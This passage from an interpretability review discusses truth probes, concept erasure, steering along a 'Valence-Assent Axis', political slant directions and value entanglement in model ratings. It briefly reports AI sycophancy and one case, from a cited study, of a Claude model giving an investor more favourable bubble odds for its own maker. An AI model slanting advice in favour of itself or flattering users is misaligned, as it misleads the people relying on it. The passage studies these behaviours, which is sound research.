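The Mahalanobis cosine can be very different from the ordinary cosine. Suppose the activations have two uncorrelated dimensions, with variances of 100 and 0.01, and two probes have weights (1, 10) and (1, −10). The probes' ordinary cosine is (1 − 100)/101 = −0.98, so they look like opposites. Their Mahalanobis cosine is (100 − 1)/(100 + 1) = 0.98, because nearly all the variation in their scores comes from the first dimension, where their weights are equal.

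A probe's AUROC on a new subject rises almost linearly with its Mahalanobis cosine to a probe trained on that subject. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) explains why. Let s be the gap between a probe's average scores for true and false statements, measured in within-class standard deviations. If the scores are normally distributed and the classes are equally large, the AUROC is Φ(s/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When the test subject's own probe separates the classes very well, the Mahalanobis cosine is close to s/√(4 + s²). At s = 1 the AUROC is 0.76 and the cosine is 0.45, and at s = 2 they are 0.92 and 0.71. Both curves flatten as s grows, so their plot against each other is almost a straight line.

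The relation held in three models and also for tasks unrelated to truth, explaining at least 93% of the variation each time. It explained less (79%) when the reference direction was a difference in means. The relation is of limited use for predicting transfer, because calculating the Mahalanobis cosine requires a probe trained on labelled examples of the new subject, and anyone who has those can measure the transfer directly. It matters here mainly because it shows that perpendicular probes are poor evidence for separate truth directions.

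### Removing truth in stages

To find directions of different generality, Ying and colleagues used two methods that erase information. The first builds on iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a probe, removes the probe's direction from every activation, trains a new probe on what is left, and repeats. Their version, stratified INLP, has two stages:

1. They trained the probes on all the datasets together. This produced a series of perpendicular general directions. The first was between 85% and 100% accurate, depending on the dataset. They then did the same for groups of related datasets, to remove what only some of them share.
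2. With all those directions gone, they ran INLP on each dataset alone. Most of the directions this produced were accurate on their own dataset and close to chance on the others.

The second stage shows that a lot of information separating true from false is specific to one kind of statement. Single probes would not have revealed this, because they transferred so well between the ordinary kinds of truth. Some of this information may be incidental, as with the residue in the sentiment experiments. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that statements written by a model can contain spurious clues, and Garg's 99% on "larger than" statements shows how much wording alone can sometimes reveal.

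The example of cheese and war shows that the first stage is weaker evidence than it looks. In the mixed arrangement, a probe trained on both topics points along (1, 1, 2). Removing this direction leaves a difference between liking and disliking of (1, −1, 0) for cheese and (−1, 1, 0) for war. In the fused arrangement, a probe trained on both topics points along (1, 1, 0), and removing that direction leaves the same two differences. The procedure therefore finds one "general" direction and some topic-specific information in both arrangements, although only the mixed one has a shared valence axis.

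The second method, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), changes the activations as little as possible while ensuring that no linear probe can predict a chosen property from them better than chance. Ying and colleagues used it to erase the difference between true and false for one kind of statement, then retrained the probes for the other kinds. Each retrained probe still worked perfectly on its own kind, so it did not depend on the erased information. But when the probes were tested on each other's kinds, some pairs still worked well and others failed completely, depending on what had been erased.

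This is hard to explain with one general direction plus one for each subject, because erasing the general direction would have broken every transfer. Ying and colleagues fitted a model in which any group of datasets can have its own directions, and it assigned the most capacity to directions shared by three to six datasets. The fit favours solutions with few groups, so the exact groups matter less than the evidence that sharing is partial. These partly shared directions form the middle of the truthfulness spectrum proposed by Ying and colleagues.

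### Steering and post-training

To see whether the model uses these directions, Ying and colleagues steered a smaller, 8-billion-parameter Llama model as it answered 1,024 factual questions. They compared the log-probability of the correct answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Steering along specific directions widened the gap by 0.05 on average, which raised the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 5%. Steering along the general direction narrowed the gap by 0.07, which lowered those odds by about 7%.

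These effects are small and were largest on questions where the model already strongly favoured the correct answer. The comparison is also biased towards the specific directions, because many of them came from factual statements and the test used factual questions. The specific direction for sycophancy did even worse than the general one, whose training data included sycophancy. The general direction may therefore have failed because it mixed factual truth with something unhelpful for this test. Or the model may use only the specific directions, as Ying and colleagues suggest.

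Some of the separation between sycophancy and ordinary truth appears to come from post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Probes trained on the ordinary kinds of truth, excluding ethics, had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of two Llama models. In the chat versions, this fell to 0.62 for the larger model and 0.59 for the smaller. Qwen models showed a similar drop in how well the probes aligned, but only with a different probe-training setting. Ying and colleagues suggest that this change could help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but did not test whether it does.

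*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) reports better transfer. Probes trained on sycophancy prompts had an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 on true and false statements in three models, and 0.61 in a fourth. But Pandey's probes read the end of the user's message and learned to detect whether the user's belief was wrong, regardless of whether the model went on to agree. Ying and colleagues read the answer itself, and only in cases where the model had given in. A model could easily represent the user's mistake in the first setting and still represent its own answer differently in the second.

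### Harder claims and direct questions

A model can only mark a claim as true if it has computed whether the claim is true. Poulis and colleagues tested this by making statements about cities and countries harder without changing the subject. Probes trained on simple statements transferred well to claims about two cities at once. They did much worse on claims such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on the two-city version of this counting task scored 0.57 on the five-city version, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on the five-city version.

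The 0.82 suggests that the model often failed to represent the answer clearly, which would limit any truth probe but does not explain the drop to 0.57. The two-city version can be solved without counting, so its probe may have picked up a simpler comparison. Longer lists also make longer sentences, and the experiments covered only models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Still, staying on one subject clearly does not guarantee transfer. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that a truth direction for medical answers largely survived a change of register, or style, but not negation or a change of corpus.

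The truth direction a probe finds can also change when the prompt asks the model to judge the statement. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with the same statements after a question such as "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, probes trained with and without the question were nearly perpendicular. The angle alone would be weak evidence of a difference, but the probes trained on bare statements also performed much worse at some layers when the question came first.

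Yet the question also improved transfer between subjects. A probe trained on sums with two operations transferred poorly to facts about cities without the question, but its AUROC rose to 0.96 with it. Perhaps a model needs a general verdict to answer "yes" or "no" on any subject, but has little need for one when it processes a bare statement.

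## Support, goodness and truth: one axis of judgment

*A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (Lu, Song and Wang, 2025) argues that a model uses much the same direction to judge whether a policy deserves support, whether a word is good and whether a claim is true. The paper calls this direction the Valence-Assent Axis, where assent means accepting a statement. If this is right, the model uses one direction across different kinds of attitude as well as across topics.

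Their main experiments used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a chat model with 48 layers. They gave it 175 value statements on 40 topics, such as "Abortion should be a legal option." In one format, the model had to answer A for support or B for opposition. In a second format, it had to give a number from 0 (complete opposition) to 9 (complete support). They recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer.

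### Finding the axis without labels

Lu and colleagues found the axis with principal component analysis. The first principal component is the direction in which the activations are most spread out, and each later component is the direction of greatest spread perpendicular to all earlier ones. Unlike a probe or a difference in means, this method uses no labels, so the first component need not be related to support.

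At layer 28, the first component accounted for 26.3% of the variance in the activations. An activation's position along it correlated at 0.892 with how strongly the model favoured "support" over "oppose", and no other component correlated above 0.3. Lu and colleagues chose this layer because the first components from the two answer formats were most alike there, with a correlation of 0.761.

The 26.3% depends partly on how the statements were chosen. The component was computed from 134 statements, selected so that the model supported about half of them. The prompts were identical apart from the statement, and each ended at the point where the model was due to answer with one of two letters. That choice can lie along a single direction, while information about 30 topics can be spread over many.

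The first component's share of the variance depends on how evenly the points are split. If a fraction p of the points lies on one side of a fixed gap, the variance due to the gap is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an even split and 0.09 for a 90:10 split. If the first component consisted entirely of such a gap, a 90:10 split would have reduced its share from 26.3% to about 11%. The 26.3% is therefore specific to this task and does not measure how much of the model's processing is evaluation.

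### From policies to headlines, words and the alphabet

Lu and colleagues then steered the model along this axis while it did other tasks. Steering towards "support" made its judgments of news headlines more positive, whether it answered with M (positive) or N (negative) or with a number from 0 to 9. The same steering made it more likely to choose the positive word from pairs such as "correct" and "incorrect", presented without a question. The fitted slope was 0.795 for 80 such pairs and 0.03, not significantly different from zero, for 20 neutral pairs such as "banana" and "apple".

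They also compared the judgment axis with a valence axis and a truth axis. For the valence axis, they asked the model whether individual words were positive or negative and took the first principal component of the model's activations. The words' positions along this axis correlated at 0.964 with their positions along the judgment axis. For the truth axis, they asked the model to call statements such as "'a' comes before 'b'" either "right" or "wrong". Here the correlation was 0.995, and in a similar test with sums it was 0.988.

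The main results held in eight models: five sizes of Qwen2.5 and one model each from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. Steering along the judgment axis changed both how much each model supported value statements and how it judged the sentiment of headlines. All eight were chat models, so it remains open whether the axis exists before post-training.

### A positive answer or a value?

The axis is taken from the point just before the model answers, and nearly all these tasks have one positive answer, such as "support", "positive" or "right". The axis may therefore represent the coming answer, as a general "yes" that is the same whether the question is about abortion, a headline or the alphabet. Such a signal would predict the model's answer on every topic without containing any information about what the model values.

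Reversing the question would separate these possibilities. Suppose a model approves of legal abortion:

| Statement and answer code | View of legal abortion | View of the statement | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Abortion should be legal", A = support | Approves | Supports | A |
| "Abortion should be illegal", A = support | Approves | Opposes | B |
| "Abortion should be legal", A = oppose | Approves | Supports | B |
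| "Abortion should be illegal", A = oppose | Approves | Opposes | A |

A direction that stored the model's view of abortion would have the same value in all four rows. A direction for assent would change sign when "legal" became "illegal", and a signal for the letter A would vary with the last column. Lu and colleagues always used A for support, and they report no comparison between statements and their reversals. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) uses a suitable design for moral dilemmas, changing "approve" to "oppose" and keeping the rest of the question the same.

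In experiments by Lu and colleagues, the axis found with A and B also shifted choices between M and N and ratings from 0 to 9, so it is not a signal for one letter. The number format mentions opposition first, so the axis is not just a preference for the first option either.

The word pairs are the best evidence that the axis involves more than "yes". Steering favoured the positive word even though the prompt contained no claim to accept. But the slope of 0.795 is an average over all the pairs, including ones closer to a verdict, such as "true" and "false". Separate results for pairs like "kind" and "cruel" would be more convincing.

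The null result for neutral pairs is less informative. Neither "banana" nor "apple" is a positive answer, so a signal for positive answers would not affect that choice either. The correlations of 0.964 and 0.995 also do not help decide the matter, because the model was about to produce a positive or negative word in both tasks, and a signal for the upcoming answer would produce high correlations in both.

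The alphabet task is a better test in models that often got it wrong. Qwen2.5-3B was only 69% accurate, and positions along the axis predicted its own answers with an AUROC of 0.999, compared with 0.719 for the truth. Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis mainly reflects the model's confidence rather than its correctness. In Qwen2.5-72B, however, the axis predicted the truth better than the model's own answers, with AUROCs of 0.999 and 0.938. This could happen if the model ranked the statements correctly but was biased towards one of the two answer words.

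### Steering the reasoning

Lu and colleagues also had the model write out its reasoning before answering, and steered it towards or away from the correct answer. Steering away often produced false reasoning that supported a false answer, which they call a coherent hallucination. On 30 factual questions, full steering away from the truth multiplied the odds of a coherent hallucination relative to sound reasoning by about 20. When asked whether toads are frogs, the model stressed their differences if steered towards "no" and their shared classification if steered towards "yes".

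They describe this as reasoning that has become subordinate to the verdict. However, they added the axis to the activations at every token, so it could have affected each step of the reasoning directly rather than through the verdict. Sometimes it changed only the answer. At the strongest setting, the 14-billion-parameter model correctly wrote that "h" comes before "i" in the alphabet, then answered "right" to the false claim that "ice" comes before "house".

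In a further test, the model evaluated 30 debatable statements, giving its reasons and a one-sentence conclusion instead of a one-word answer. Steering moved both the reasons and the conclusion from opposition towards support, and it moved the conclusion more. A signal for assent would have this effect, unlike one that affected only the choice of an answer word. Steering increased support for whatever statement the model was given, and the statements, which included a flat Earth, a ban on unpaid internships and the legalization of online sports betting, have no system of values in common.

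The axis is therefore probably broader than a bare "yes", since it also favours positive words, but there is little evidence that it stores the model's values. Lu and colleagues call it a control signal for assent. They predict that it would have little effect on questions that require no endorsement, such as "3 + 8 = ?", but they did not test this.

### Agreement with both sides

In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) tested a related direction, the difference in means between agreement and disagreement, using both sides of each topic. For example, a user told an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that cats are better than dogs and, in separate trials, that dogs are better than cats. On 7 of 25 topics the model usually agreed with both sides, so its agreement did not indicate a preference for either.

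Steering away from agreement made the model agree less with both sides of such topics and with true statements, such as that the Earth is round. Agreement started above 90% in both cases, but fell by 89% on the topics and by 14% on the true statements. The direction thus affected agreement in general, but agreement with facts was much harder to change. The same test would work for the Valence-Assent Axis. If the axis represents assent, steering towards "support" should increase agreement with both sides, whereas changing the model's preferences should increase agreement with one side and reduce it with the other.

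Other work suggests that answering affects these directions. Poulis and colleagues found that asking whether a statement was correct changed the truth direction only if the prompt also contained a cue to answer. Without that cue, the direction was close to the one for bare statements. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that directions for correctness, safety and social bias generally follow how the model spreads probability over its own possible answers. Judgment and answering are also hard to separate in research on moral judgment. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026), for example, scores a verdict as the probability of positive answer words minus that of negative ones.

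A single axis also can't cover everything positive a model writes. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) compared directions for praising the user, agreeing with a correct claim and agreeing with a false one. In a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, the two agreement directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 in the early layers but only 0.07 by layer 25. The praise direction stayed nearly perpendicular to both (cosine similarity below 0.2), and steering along it changed how much the model praised the user but barely affected agreement.

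These results are compatible with a judgment axis. Vennemeyer and colleagues took activations from the end of a sentence, while Lu and colleagues took them just before an answer. The praise direction also contrasts flattery with its absence, not positive with negative. But the results show that a model can represent praise for the user separately from agreement with what the user said.

### Similar scores on different axes

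The correlations of 0.964 and 0.995 are between scores along the axes. When Lu and colleagues compared the axis vectors directly, the judgment axis correlated less strongly with the others, at 0.556 with the valence axis and 0.640 with the truth axis. Across the eight models, these correlations ranged from 0.327 to 0.684 for valence and from 0.382 to 0.804 for truth. The correlation between two vectors is close to their cosine similarity when their entries average about zero.

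Both sets of figures can be right, because two directions can differ mainly along dimensions in which the activations barely vary, as the truth probes did. Suppose the cosine between the judgment and valence axes is 0.556, and the word activations vary five times as much along the valence axis as along the part of the judgment axis perpendicular to it. Scores on the two axes would then correlate at about 0.96. Text that varies more in the other directions could get quite different scores on the two axes.

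### Political slant is not support

A political position also applies to many topics, but it is a different quantity from support for whatever is being discussed. Consider two policies:

| | Gun control | Abortion ban |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal speaker | Supports | Opposes |
| Conservative speaker | Opposes | Supports |

Each speaker supports one policy and opposes the other, so a model can't infer slant from support without knowing which side favours the policy. If a researcher trains a probe on gun control alone, where every supporter in the data is liberal, they can't tell whether it has learned support or slant. A probe that had learned support would label the conservative who favours an abortion ban as a liberal. A truth probe that reverses on statements containing "not" has the same problem.

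Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, looked for political slant using prompts that named no policy. They asked three models, each with about 7 billion parameters, to write a statement by each of 552 named US politicians. They then trained probes to predict each politician's position on a standard liberal–conservative scale based on voting records. The probes used the outputs of individual attention heads, the units in a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens.

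The best single head in each model predicted the positions of politicians left out of training with a rank correlation of about 0.85. Non-linear probes did about equally well. Much of this correlation could come from identifying each politician's party. If there were two parties of equal size whose scores did not overlap, a probe that identified the party perfectly but ordered the members of each party at random would have a rank correlation of 0.75. To reach 0.85, it would need a correlation of about 0.4 within each party. On these assumptions, the probes captured some differences among members of the same party, but ranked them less accurately than they ranked politicians overall.

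Without further training, the probes also predicted the slant of 400 news outlets, with rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.80. This is good evidence that the direction reflects more than memorized voting scores of politicians. Kim and colleagues then used steering to change the slant of essays the models wrote about nine issues. Steering strength correlated with the essays' slant at 0.61 for the Llama model, 0.40 for Mistral and 0.38 for Vicuna. The effect was positive on all nine issues and most reliable on immigration and abortion. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) reports similar steering in several languages.

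The steering test alone would not distinguish slant from support, because American liberals tend to favour most of the issues as named, including gun control, same-sex marriage and immigration. Adding issues that liberals tend to oppose, such as an abortion ban, would fix this. Kim and colleagues trained the direction on names, with no policy to support or oppose, which suggests that it represents slant.

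This slant belongs to the politician or outlet the model is imitating, so it need not be the model's own. A model's political statements depend heavily on the role it is playing. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) gave seven leading models a range of deliberately ideological personas. The persona explained about 88% to 93% of the variation in the models' economic and social positions, while the choice of model explained less than 3%.

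Slant may be partly topic-specific. In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained left-leaning and right-leaning versions of four models on one political topic at a time. About 4.35% of neurons differed strongly between the two versions for all six topics (general neurons), and about 0.65% did so for only some (topic-specific neurons). Copying the general neurons' activations from a right-leaning version into the original model moved its answers to the right on every topic, while copying those of the topic-specific neurons mainly affected the topic in question.

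That resembles the mixed arrangement, with a shared part and topic-specific parts. But the general group was nearly seven times as large, which could explain some of its wider effect. The method also selected neurons by how much they changed, so the general group could include neurons that respond to a style change common to all the training.

Models may also represent more than one kind of political slant. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, used separate left–right directions for economic, diplomatic, civil and social questions. At layer 8 of a Llama model, the direction for economic equality, which they class as left-wing, had a correlation of 0.85 with the one for state authority, which they class as right-wing. By layer 28 the correlation was −0.17. The early figure may have little to do with politics, since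 left-wing and right-wing statements barely differed in the early layers. Stronger evidence for separate slants is that the four specialized probes did better on new kinds of political statements than a probe trained on a single left–right axis.

### Stance, sentiment and topic

Stance can also differ from emotional tone, as in "It breaks my heart how they treated the senator", which is sad but supports the senator. In *What is Sentiment Meant to Mean to Language Models?*, Burnham (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and a small Llama model label tweets for sentiment, emotional valence and stance in separate prompts. The sentiment labels agreed more with the valence labels than with the stance labels.

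On 2,390 tweets about politicians, all three models matched the human stance labels best when asked for stance. Asking for sentiment came second, and asking for valence did worst. These results are based on the models' answers, so they don't show how stance and valence are stored. They still complicate the finding that steering along an axis of support changes judgments of headlines, because judging a headline's tone and deciding whether to support a policy require different information about the text, even if the model uses the same direction to express both judgments.

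Training a model to distinguish stances can also make it worse at distinguishing topics. Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, studied models that turn each text into one vector and search for texts with similar vectors. They searched for arguments that supported or attacked a claim. With the strongest model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, 39.7% of the results were on the right topic but had the wrong stance. They then trained the model on examples that contrasted arguments for and against the same claim, which cut these errors to 2%. On another set of arguments, however, the share of results with the right stance but the wrong topic rose from 5.6% to 12.9%, an effect they call "topical collapse".

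This trade-off can occur even when stance and topic are represented separately. In the separate arrangement from the cheese and war example, liked cheese is (3, 0, 1), disliked cheese is (3, 0, −1) and liked war is (0, 3, 1). In a search for liked cheese, disliked cheese has a cosine similarity of 0.8 and liked war has 0.1. If training triples the valence number and changes nothing else, those similarities become 0 and 0.5. The topic is still fully represented, but it counts for less in the comparison, so an imperfect match is more likely to be off-topic.

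The training examples did little to prevent this, because every wrong answer in them was on the right topic. Sparacino and colleagues next trained the models on a mixture that included off-topic arguments, along with arguments rewritten to reverse the stance while keeping most of the wording. On a separate test set, this reduced Qwen's off-topic results from 11.7% to 7.8%, and the resulting version had the best overall precision of those they compared. Two older models did less well. In one, Instructor-XL, adding off-topic examples cut off-topic results from 10.1% to 5.1%, but results with the wrong stance rose from 17.5% to 31.4%.

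## Moral goodness in ratings of grammar and price

A kind deed, a correct sentence and an expensive watch are all good in some sense. People rarely confuse the three, but a language model might fail to distinguish them if it used a single direction for everything positive. A model could separate attitudes from topics without separating these kinds of value. Suppose the third number in the cheese and war example rose for kind acts, correct sentences and expensive objects alike. It would work on every topic and so pass the transfer test, but it wouldn't show whether a sentence was kind or merely correct.

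*Value as Semantic Embedding* (2023) proposed measuring moral value and pleasantness as separate quantities in a model's representation of text. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested whether models keep moral, grammatical and economic value separate. They call a failure to do so "value entanglement".

### Seventeen deeds, four versions each

They wrote 17 short first-person sentences, seven about good deeds, three about neutral acts and seven about bad deeds. Each sentence has four versions with increasingly many grammatical errors, for 68 in total. One pair is "I donated my kidney to save a stranger's life" and "I donating my kidney save a stranger's life". On scales from −10 to 10, people gave the two almost the same moral rating (9.05 and 9.53) but very different grammar ratings (8.88 and −3.71).

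A second set of 68 sentences describes the same deeds but adds an irrelevant object at one of four price levels. In the kidney sentence, a nurse wears a watch that ranges from a $25 Casio to a $39,500 Patek Philippe. The moral value of the deed is independent of grammar in the first set and of price in the second, so a model that distinguishes these qualities should give uncorrelated ratings.

Separate groups of people rated the first set for morality and for grammar, and their average ratings correlated at 0.05. For price, Cho and colleagues used retail prices as the standard and collected no human ratings, so it is unknown whether people would also price a watch somewhat lower if it appeared in a story about a crime.

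### Which models mix them up

The models rated the same sentences on the same scale, ten at a time. The table gives the correlation between a model's moral ratings and its ratings of grammar or price. A dash means Cho and colleagues found no significant entanglement.

| Model | Morality and grammar | Morality and price |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.39 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3 14B | – | 0.76 |
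| Gemma 3 4B | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | – |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.41 | 0.89 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | – | – |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | – | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.4 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | – |

Of the 31 models, 11 mixed morality with grammar and 19 mixed it with price. The two problems do not always occur together. Gemma 3 27B mixed morality with grammar but not with price, and Qwen3 14B did the reverse.

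Model size did not predict entanglement. In the Qwen2.5 family, the correlation with grammar was 0.46 at 7 billion parameters, 0.33 at 32 billion and 0.39 at 72 billion. In the Qwen3 family, the correlation with price was 0.67 at 8 billion parameters, 0.34 at 32 billion and 0.53 at 235 billion.

Recent closed models, whose weights are not public, did better. None of the GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 models mixed morality with grammar, and only the lightest GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 models mixed it with price. The much older GPT-3.5 mixed morality with both grammar and price.

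A model that passes this test may still have values that affect its other judgments. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who is considering investing in an AI company and asks how likely the AI bubble is to pop. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic, which makes Claude, than when it was OpenAI.

### Morality affects the other ratings, but not the reverse

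The influence runs almost entirely from moral goodness to grammar ratings. Qwen2.5 7B's moral ratings correlated at 0.97 with human moral ratings and 0.05 with human grammar ratings. Its grammar ratings correlated at 0.74 with human grammar ratings, but also at 0.43 with human moral ratings. For grammar, it gave −3.77 to a flawless sentence about abandoning one's children and 9.29 to a sentence about funding clean water, although the second sentence, as printed, contains an error.

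Price ratings show the same asymmetry. When Qwen2.5 7B rated the objects on their own, its ratings correlated at 0.78 with the logarithm of the retail price. When the objects appeared in the sentences, that correlation fell to 0.24, while its ratings correlated at 0.73 with morality.

Part of the asymmetry may come from how the sentences were written. The deeds are extreme and central to each sentence, while the watch or coat is deliberately kept in the background. A test with a trivial deed and a stolen superyacht might find some influence in the other direction.

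Models that mix morality with grammar also seem to be worse at judging grammar in general. If moral content were just added to an otherwise sound judgment, subtracting it would raise Qwen2.5 7B's correlation with human grammar ratings from 0.74 to 0.74/√(1 − 0.43²) ≈ 0.82. That is still below the 0.88 to 0.96 reached by three models that did not mix the two (Mistral Small 24B, Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o mini). Perhaps a model relies more on its overall impression of a sentence when it is weak at judging grammar.

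### Wording, rare text and pleasantness

Moral goodness can affect a model's grammar ratings in two ways. The model may represent grammaticality and moral goodness as one quantity, or it may represent them separately and use both when it answers. The ratings would look the same in either case, but changing the prompt gives some indication of which is happening.

Cho and colleagues tried three changes on the models that had shown entanglement. This table gives the number that still had a significant correlation.

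| Change to the prompt | Grammar (of 11 models) | Price (of 19 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of the quality | 6 | 5 |
| Examples with ratings | 10 | 16 |
| Step-by-step reasoning before the rating | 0 | 4 |

Step-by-step reasoning removed the effect on grammar in every model, so the models had the information needed to rate grammar separately but failed to use it properly when they had to give a number immediately.

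The price question may also have been unclear. The original prompt asked models to "rate the sentence in terms of the value of the purchasable good involved", and "value" can mean goodness as well as price. Several sentences also mention more than one thing that could be bought, such as a new phone and a handbag. In OLMo, the correlation between morality and price fell from 0.89 to about zero with each of the three changes, which suggests that the unclear question caused the original correlation. This doesn't explain the result for Gemma 3 4B, whose correlation stayed between 0.80 and 0.95.

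For grammar, the examples increased the unwanted correlation with moral goodness in 10 of the 11 models, and it reached 0.72 in Qwen2.5 7B. One possible reason is that the well-formed examples were also more pleasant. The best one describes children playing happily in a garden, while one of the faulty ones describes a boy missing school.

Another explanation is that the model gives low ratings to any unusual text, whether the deed or the grammar is unusual. Cho and colleagues checked this in Qwen2.5 7B using perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to the model. Perplexity was strongly related to the grammar ratings (−0.59) but not significantly to the moral ratings (−0.15). Controlling for perplexity left a correlation of 0.49 between the grammar and moral ratings. In a new set of sentences with similar perplexity at each level of error, the correlation was 0.40. The unusualness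 of the text is therefore not a good explanation for the correlation, at least in this model.

General valence is harder to rule out. Good deeds are usually pleasant to read about and bad ones unpleasant, so the ratings might reflect pleasantness instead of morality. When Claude Opus 4.8 rated the original sentences for both morality and pleasantness, the correlation was 1.00, so those sentences can't separate the two explanations.

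Cho and colleagues wrote morally neutral sentences about pleasant or unpleasant things, such as a hot bath or a dead rat. In all 11 models, pleasantness affected grammar ratings less than morality did, with an average correlation of 0.18 compared with 0.37. The correlation with pleasantness was significant in only one model. The researchers conclude that the effect on grammar ratings comes from moral content rather than pleasantness.

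This conclusion is too strong. All 11 correlations with pleasantness were positive, and with 68 sentences a correlation has to reach about 0.24 to be significant. A dead rat is less extreme than an attack on a crowd, so a general valence signal could also produce a weaker effect here.

For price, the same test considerably supports the valence explanation. Pleasantness correlated significantly with price ratings in 8 of the 19 models. In Qwen2.5 7B the correlation was 0.85, higher than the 0.73 for morality. An unpleasant setting lowered this model's price ratings even when no one did anything wrong.

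In a further test, Cho and colleagues paired good deeds with unpleasant circumstances and bad deeds with pleasant ones. In one pair, a market trader returns an overpayment after a terrible morning or keeps it after an excellent one. This lowered the correlation between morality and pleasantness to 0.57 in the grammar set and 0.67 in the price set. After they controlled for pleasantness, Qwen2.5 7B's moral ratings still correlated at 0.30 with its grammar ratings and 0.46 with its price ratings.

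Moral content therefore seems to have its own effect in Qwen2.5 7B, and pleasantness has one too, at least on price ratings. The test also used new scenarios, so the original result does not depend on quirks of the first 17 deeds. But Cho and colleagues focused on this one model, and the pleasantness ratings came from Claude rather than people.

### Moral content along the grammar and price directions

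In the open-weight models, Cho and colleagues computed a direction for each kind of value, using the difference in mean last-token activations over 48 pairs of examples. The grammar pairs were nearly identical sentences, such as one with "I go" and one with "I goes". The price pairs were objects, such as a Fabergé egg and a plastic Easter egg.

The moral pairs were much less closely matched. One contrasts smuggling water into a city at war with detonating a nuclear device under the sea. Many of the bad deeds involve advanced technology and most of the good ones don't, so the moral direction may contain some information about topic.

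Cho and colleagues checked the directions on other material, including 464 moral scenarios with human ratings, corrected and uncorrected sentences, and 98 objects with known prices. They then measured how far the 68 sentences in each set lay along the directions.

In layer 21 of Qwen2.5 7B, the reported statistics imply that the moral level of the deed accounted for about 36% of the variation along the grammar direction, while the level of error accounted for 27%. Errors had no significant effect along the moral direction. The activations show the same asymmetry as the ratings.

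In other models, the activations and the ratings did not always agree. They agreed in Mistral Small 24B, where the moral level accounted for about 6% of the variation along the grammar direction and errors for 69%, and the ratings did not mix morality with grammar. But in Qwen3 8B, the moral level accounted for 30% of the variation, although the grammar ratings showed no significant entanglement with morality. Later layers of that model may correct for the overlap or take grammar information from somewhere else.

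The results for price are harder to interpret. In layer 9 of Qwen2.5 7B, the moral level accounted for about 69% of the variation along the price direction, while the object's price accounted for less than 4%, which was not significant. Because the direction barely responds to price in these sentences, we can't learn much from it about how the model represents price. This weak response may be partly due to the method. The direction came from bare names of objects, but in many sentences the object appears well before the last token, and the activation at the last token may contain little information about it.

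The sign of the relation also changes between layers. In layer 17 of Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation between positions along the moral and price directions was −0.80, so sentences about good deeds lay toward the cheap end. The model still gave the objects in those sentences higher price ratings, so the ratings can't have come directly from the price direction in that layer.

A direction computed from famous branded luxury goods could represent familiarity instead of price. Cho and colleagues replaced the branded items with generic ones, such as "famous painting" for "Banksy painting", and computed the direction again. The highest correlation between the moral and price positions rose from 0.43 to 0.78 in Qwen2.5 7B, so brands in the pairs did not create the overlap, although the test sentences still contained brands. The estimates also depend heavily on the choice of pairs. In layer 36 of Gemma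 2 9B, the same change raised the correlation from 0.15 to 0.95.

Embedding models, which turn text into single vectors, gave a similar result for grammar. Cho and colleagues computed a grammar direction in an OpenAI embedding model by subtracting phrases such as "poorly written" from phrases such as "well written". Positions along this direction correlated at 0.68 with human moral ratings but only 0.14 with human grammar ratings. The direction measured grammar poorly. A sentence can contain errors without being about bad writing, and the phrases may have captured only what it means to call something good.

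### Flipping the moral direction

Cho and colleagues next intervened on the moral direction while the models gave their ratings. For an activation **x** and a direction **d** of length 1, they computed

**x**′ = **x** − α(**d** · **x**)**d**.

Setting α = 1 gives ordinary ablation. Setting α = 2 reverses the sign of the component along the direction, which Cho and colleagues call double ablation. For the liked-cheese activation (4, 0, 1), where the last number is valence, ordinary ablation gives (4, 0, 0) and double ablation gives (4, 0, −1). Cho and colleagues intervened at every token, one layer at a time, and mainly used double ablation because its effects were more consistent and selective.

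They first checked that the direction mattered for moral judgment. Applying the intervention in the middle layers of Qwen2.5 7B lowered the correlation between the model's and humans' ratings of the 464 moral scenarios from 0.92 to 0.68. The direction came from 48 unrelated pairs, so its effect is not tied to one topic.

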